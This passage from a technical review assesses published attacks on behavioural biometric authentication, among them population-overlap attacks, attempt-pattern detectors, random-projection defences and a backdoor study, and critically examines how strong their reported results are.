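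The population average can be a poor guess for an attacker when people fall into groups. If half the population has a value of 0.2 for some feature and the other half has 0.8, nobody has a value near the average of 0.5. Habib and colleagues therefore group similar samples first. Within each group, they draw a box around each person's usual range for every feature and look for places where many people's boxes overlap. The attack submits the centre of the most promising overlap and, if the system rejects it, moves on to another.

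They tested this on five types of behaviour, using half of the people in each dataset as victims and the other half to plan the attack. The table gives the results for their neural network. The last column is a rough benchmark that assumes five random strangers each make one attempt, each with an independent chance of passing equal to the equal error rate (EER).

| Behaviour | EER | Users compromised on first attempt | Users compromised within five | Five random strangers |
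|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 23% | 36% | 91% | 73% |
| Phone gait | 13% | 25% | 65% | 50% |
| Voice | 4% | 16% | 34% | 18% |
| Mouse | 32% | 75% | 86% | 85% |
| Laptop typing | 6% | 20% | – | 27% |

For every type of behaviour, the computed sample succeeded much more often on the first attempt than a random stranger would. Within five attempts, its advantage was smaller, and for mouse movements it almost disappeared. Many of the successes against touch therefore come from the system's high error rate for a single swipe, which would also let in many strangers.

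The benchmark is probably too high in one respect, because differences between users reduce the chance of success over several attempts, as they did with random vectors. But the error rates it is based on may be too low. The researchers seem to have measured them with impostors whose data was also used to train the network, while the attack used data from people who were not in the training set.

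Older statistical attacks did worse. Within five attempts, the best of them compromised 74% of touch users, 28% of gait users and 11% of voice users. The gait and voice figures are below the benchmark for random strangers. An attack that stays close to the population average keeps succeeding against the same vulnerable users, so extra attempts add little.

The EER was a poor guide to how well a system withstood these attacks. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, typing and gait had similar EERs (11% and 15%), but the attack was noticeably more successful against gait. Overlap between people explained more. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.79 for touch, 0.75 for mouse movements and 0.44 for typing.

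Training on random noise would probably do little against typical samples, because they lie among real people's data. Training on the artificial impostors of Agrawal and colleagues is more likely to help. It halved the success of a simpler population attack on touch authentication.

### Can the system notice the attack?

Limiting the number of attempts doesn't solve the problem for touch, since more than a third of users are compromised after one attempt. It helps more with voice, where allowing one attempt instead of five would roughly halve the number of compromised users. But, as with random vectors, a very strict limit would lock out many real users.

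Habib and colleagues therefore tried to distinguish a failed attack from a user's unlucky rejection. After a rejection, a statistical attacker usually tries something very different, while a real user's next sample tends to be similar to the last. For two consecutive samples *S*₁ and *S*₂, the detector computes

*P* = *w*₁*D*(*S*₁, *C*) + *w*₂*D*(*S*₂, *C*) + *w*₃*D*(*S*₁, *S*₂) + *w*₄*R*,

where *D* is cosine distance, *C* is the centre of the user's earlier samples, *R* is the number of samples that the classifier rejected, and the *w* values are weights. It raises an alarm if *P* is above the 97th percentile for the user's own samples.

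On average, this detected 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of the user's samples. With three samples instead of two, it detected 98% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Some results were weaker than these averages. Against the overlap attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, it detected only 70% of attacks on touch and 68% on gait with two samples, and 100% and 78% with three.

The test included only users who had survived the first attempt, so the detector can't help the 36% of touch users whom the neural network fails to protect against the first sample. False alarms could also annoy users. At a rate of 3%, a user would trigger about three alarms in every hundred swipes if the detector checked every pair of consecutive swipes. The system would therefore need a mild response, such as asking for a PIN, instead of locking the account.

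An attacker who knew about the detector could keep each new sample close to the last one to avoid triggering it. Habib and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such an attacker would need so many tries that an ordinary limit on attempts would stop them. That is plausible, because one of the older attacks moves in small steps and was usually much slower. But they didn't test an attack designed to take the largest steps possible without triggering the alarm.

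### Hiding the training data's exact form

Random projections are a defence against adversarial examples. A random projection multiplies a feature vector by a random matrix to produce a vector with fewer entries, and an approximate inverse then restores the original number of entries. For example, adding the two features of (0.6, 0.2) gives 0.8, and the inverse turns that into (0.4, 0.4), which keeps their sum but loses their difference. With many features and a moderate reduction in their number, the result stays fairly close to the original.

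In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections*, Islam and Anam (2024) add these altered copies to the training data. The user's phone keeps the random matrices secret. Islam and Anam tested the defence on voice recordings from 86 people and circle drawings from 193. The table gives the reported success rates of adversarial examples.

| Data and attack | Ordinary training | Training with projected copies |
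|---|---|---|
| Voice, FGSM | 99.08% | 1.28% |
| Voice, JSMA | 99.12% | 1.77% |
| Drawing, FGSM | 83.37% | 1.07% |
| Drawing, JSMA | 83.46% | 9.27% |

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The attacks on the undefended networks worked best with the smallest changes reported, 0.001 for voice and 0.0001 for drawings, and less well as the changes grew. Larger changes normally fool a network more often, at least until they become extreme.

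The accuracy figures are also doubtful. Adding the projected copies raised validation accuracy on drawings from 81.21% to 99.88%. But the researchers split the data after adding the copies, so the training and validation data could contain nearly identical copies of the same drawing.

The larger problem is that the attacker in the test didn't adapt to the defence. Islam and Anam computed the adversarial examples on the undefended network and submitted them unchanged to the defended one, which tests how well the examples transfer between the two. They argue that an attacker can't train a similar defended network without the secret matrices. But the attacker knows how the matrices are generated, so they could generate their own, train a network on the resulting copies, and compute new examples on it. Islam and Anam leave testing against attackers with more realistic knowledge to future work.

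The threat model also gives the attacker the user's original profile, intercepted on its way to the server. The attacker might then not need an adversarial example, since they could replay the user's real samples. Random projections in the training data would not stop this, because the defended network should still recognise the user.

So neither the detector nor the projections have been tested against an attack designed to defeat them. Limits on attempts, unlike those defences, don't depend on secrecy. But they only restrict what an attacker can learn from the live system, so they don't stop someone who prepares a sample on a copied model and submits it once.

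### From a computed signal to a real sensor

If the phone measures behaviour itself, an attacker has to turn the computed numbers into real movements. There may be no swipe or drawing with exactly the 30 or 65 feature values that the inverse network produces, in which case the attacker would have to find one that comes close.

Adversarial examples can also be hard to reproduce physically because they can depend on tiny, precise changes. If an attack requires moving each of 600 readings by 0.035, small errors in a robot's movements could cancel it out. Changes to several motion sensors must also be consistent with each other, since tilting a phone affects both its measured rotation and the measured direction of gravity. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difficulty of physically producing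 coordinated changes across sensors, though for systems that recognise activities rather than people.

Imitating typical behaviour gives an attacker more room for error, because a swipe from the middle of a region shared by many people can be slightly wrong and still pass. In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha used a Lego robot to swipe on a real phone, basing the swipes on population statistics. According to Habib and colleagues, this raised the classifiers' EERs by between 339% and 1,000%. In a later test of seven touch classifiers, statistical attacks raised false acceptance rates from 17–32% to over 70%. These results show that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the classifier, at least for touch.

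An attacker can sometimes fake motion readings without physically producing the movement. Habib and colleagues mention software that can manipulate an Android phone's motion-sensor readings without full control of the operating system. A defence that relies on the difficulty of moving a phone correctly would not stop this attack.

Combining signals may still make attacks harder. Habib and colleagues describe a 20-person study by Stanciu and colleagues (2016) in which a statistical attack produced EERs of 31.5% to 50.6% against typing alone but only 0.2% to 14.9% against typing combined with motion. Acar and colleagues (2020) found that statistical attacks on typing measured with a smartwatch worked no better than ordinary impostors. Both studies used older attacks, so it isn't clear how well the combination would withstand an attack that looks for overlaps.

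### Phone studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent phone studies have mostly examined other kinds of computed attack. Gupta and colleagues found that samples from generative adversarial networks seriously threatened the face component of their system, but not the component that recognises how users pick up the phone. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) describes a generator that computes a different disturbance for each recording to attack models that recognise gait and activities. The attack doesn't require changing the model or its training.

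Lahrech and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on two metric-learning networks in 2026. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of other people's training samples and labels them as the victim's. The network should then learn to accept anyone whose data contain the trigger. The attacker knows the general type of network and how the system prepares its data, but not the weights. The table gives the share of samples that the LSTM accepted, followed by the share that the convolutional network accepted.

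| Task | Ordinary impostors, clean training | Ordinary impostors, poisoned training | Samples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 16% / 18% | 24% / 27% | 29% / 35% |
| Reading | 18% / 20% | 23% / 26% | 31% / 36% |
| Gallery swiping | 26% / 29% | 32% / 36% | 25% / 30% |
| Tapping | 33% / 33% | 40% / 40% | 41% / 48% |

The trigger added little, although the paper presents the attack as effective and stealthy. For gallery swiping, both networks accepted samples with the trigger less often than ordinary impostor samples. For the other tasks, the trigger raised acceptance by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Most of the damage came from poisoning the training data, which made the networks worse at rejecting impostors, with or without the trigger, and at recognising the user. The LSTM's acceptance of genuine typing fell from 84% to 76%. A provider could detect this drop by testing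 each new model on clean data before using it.
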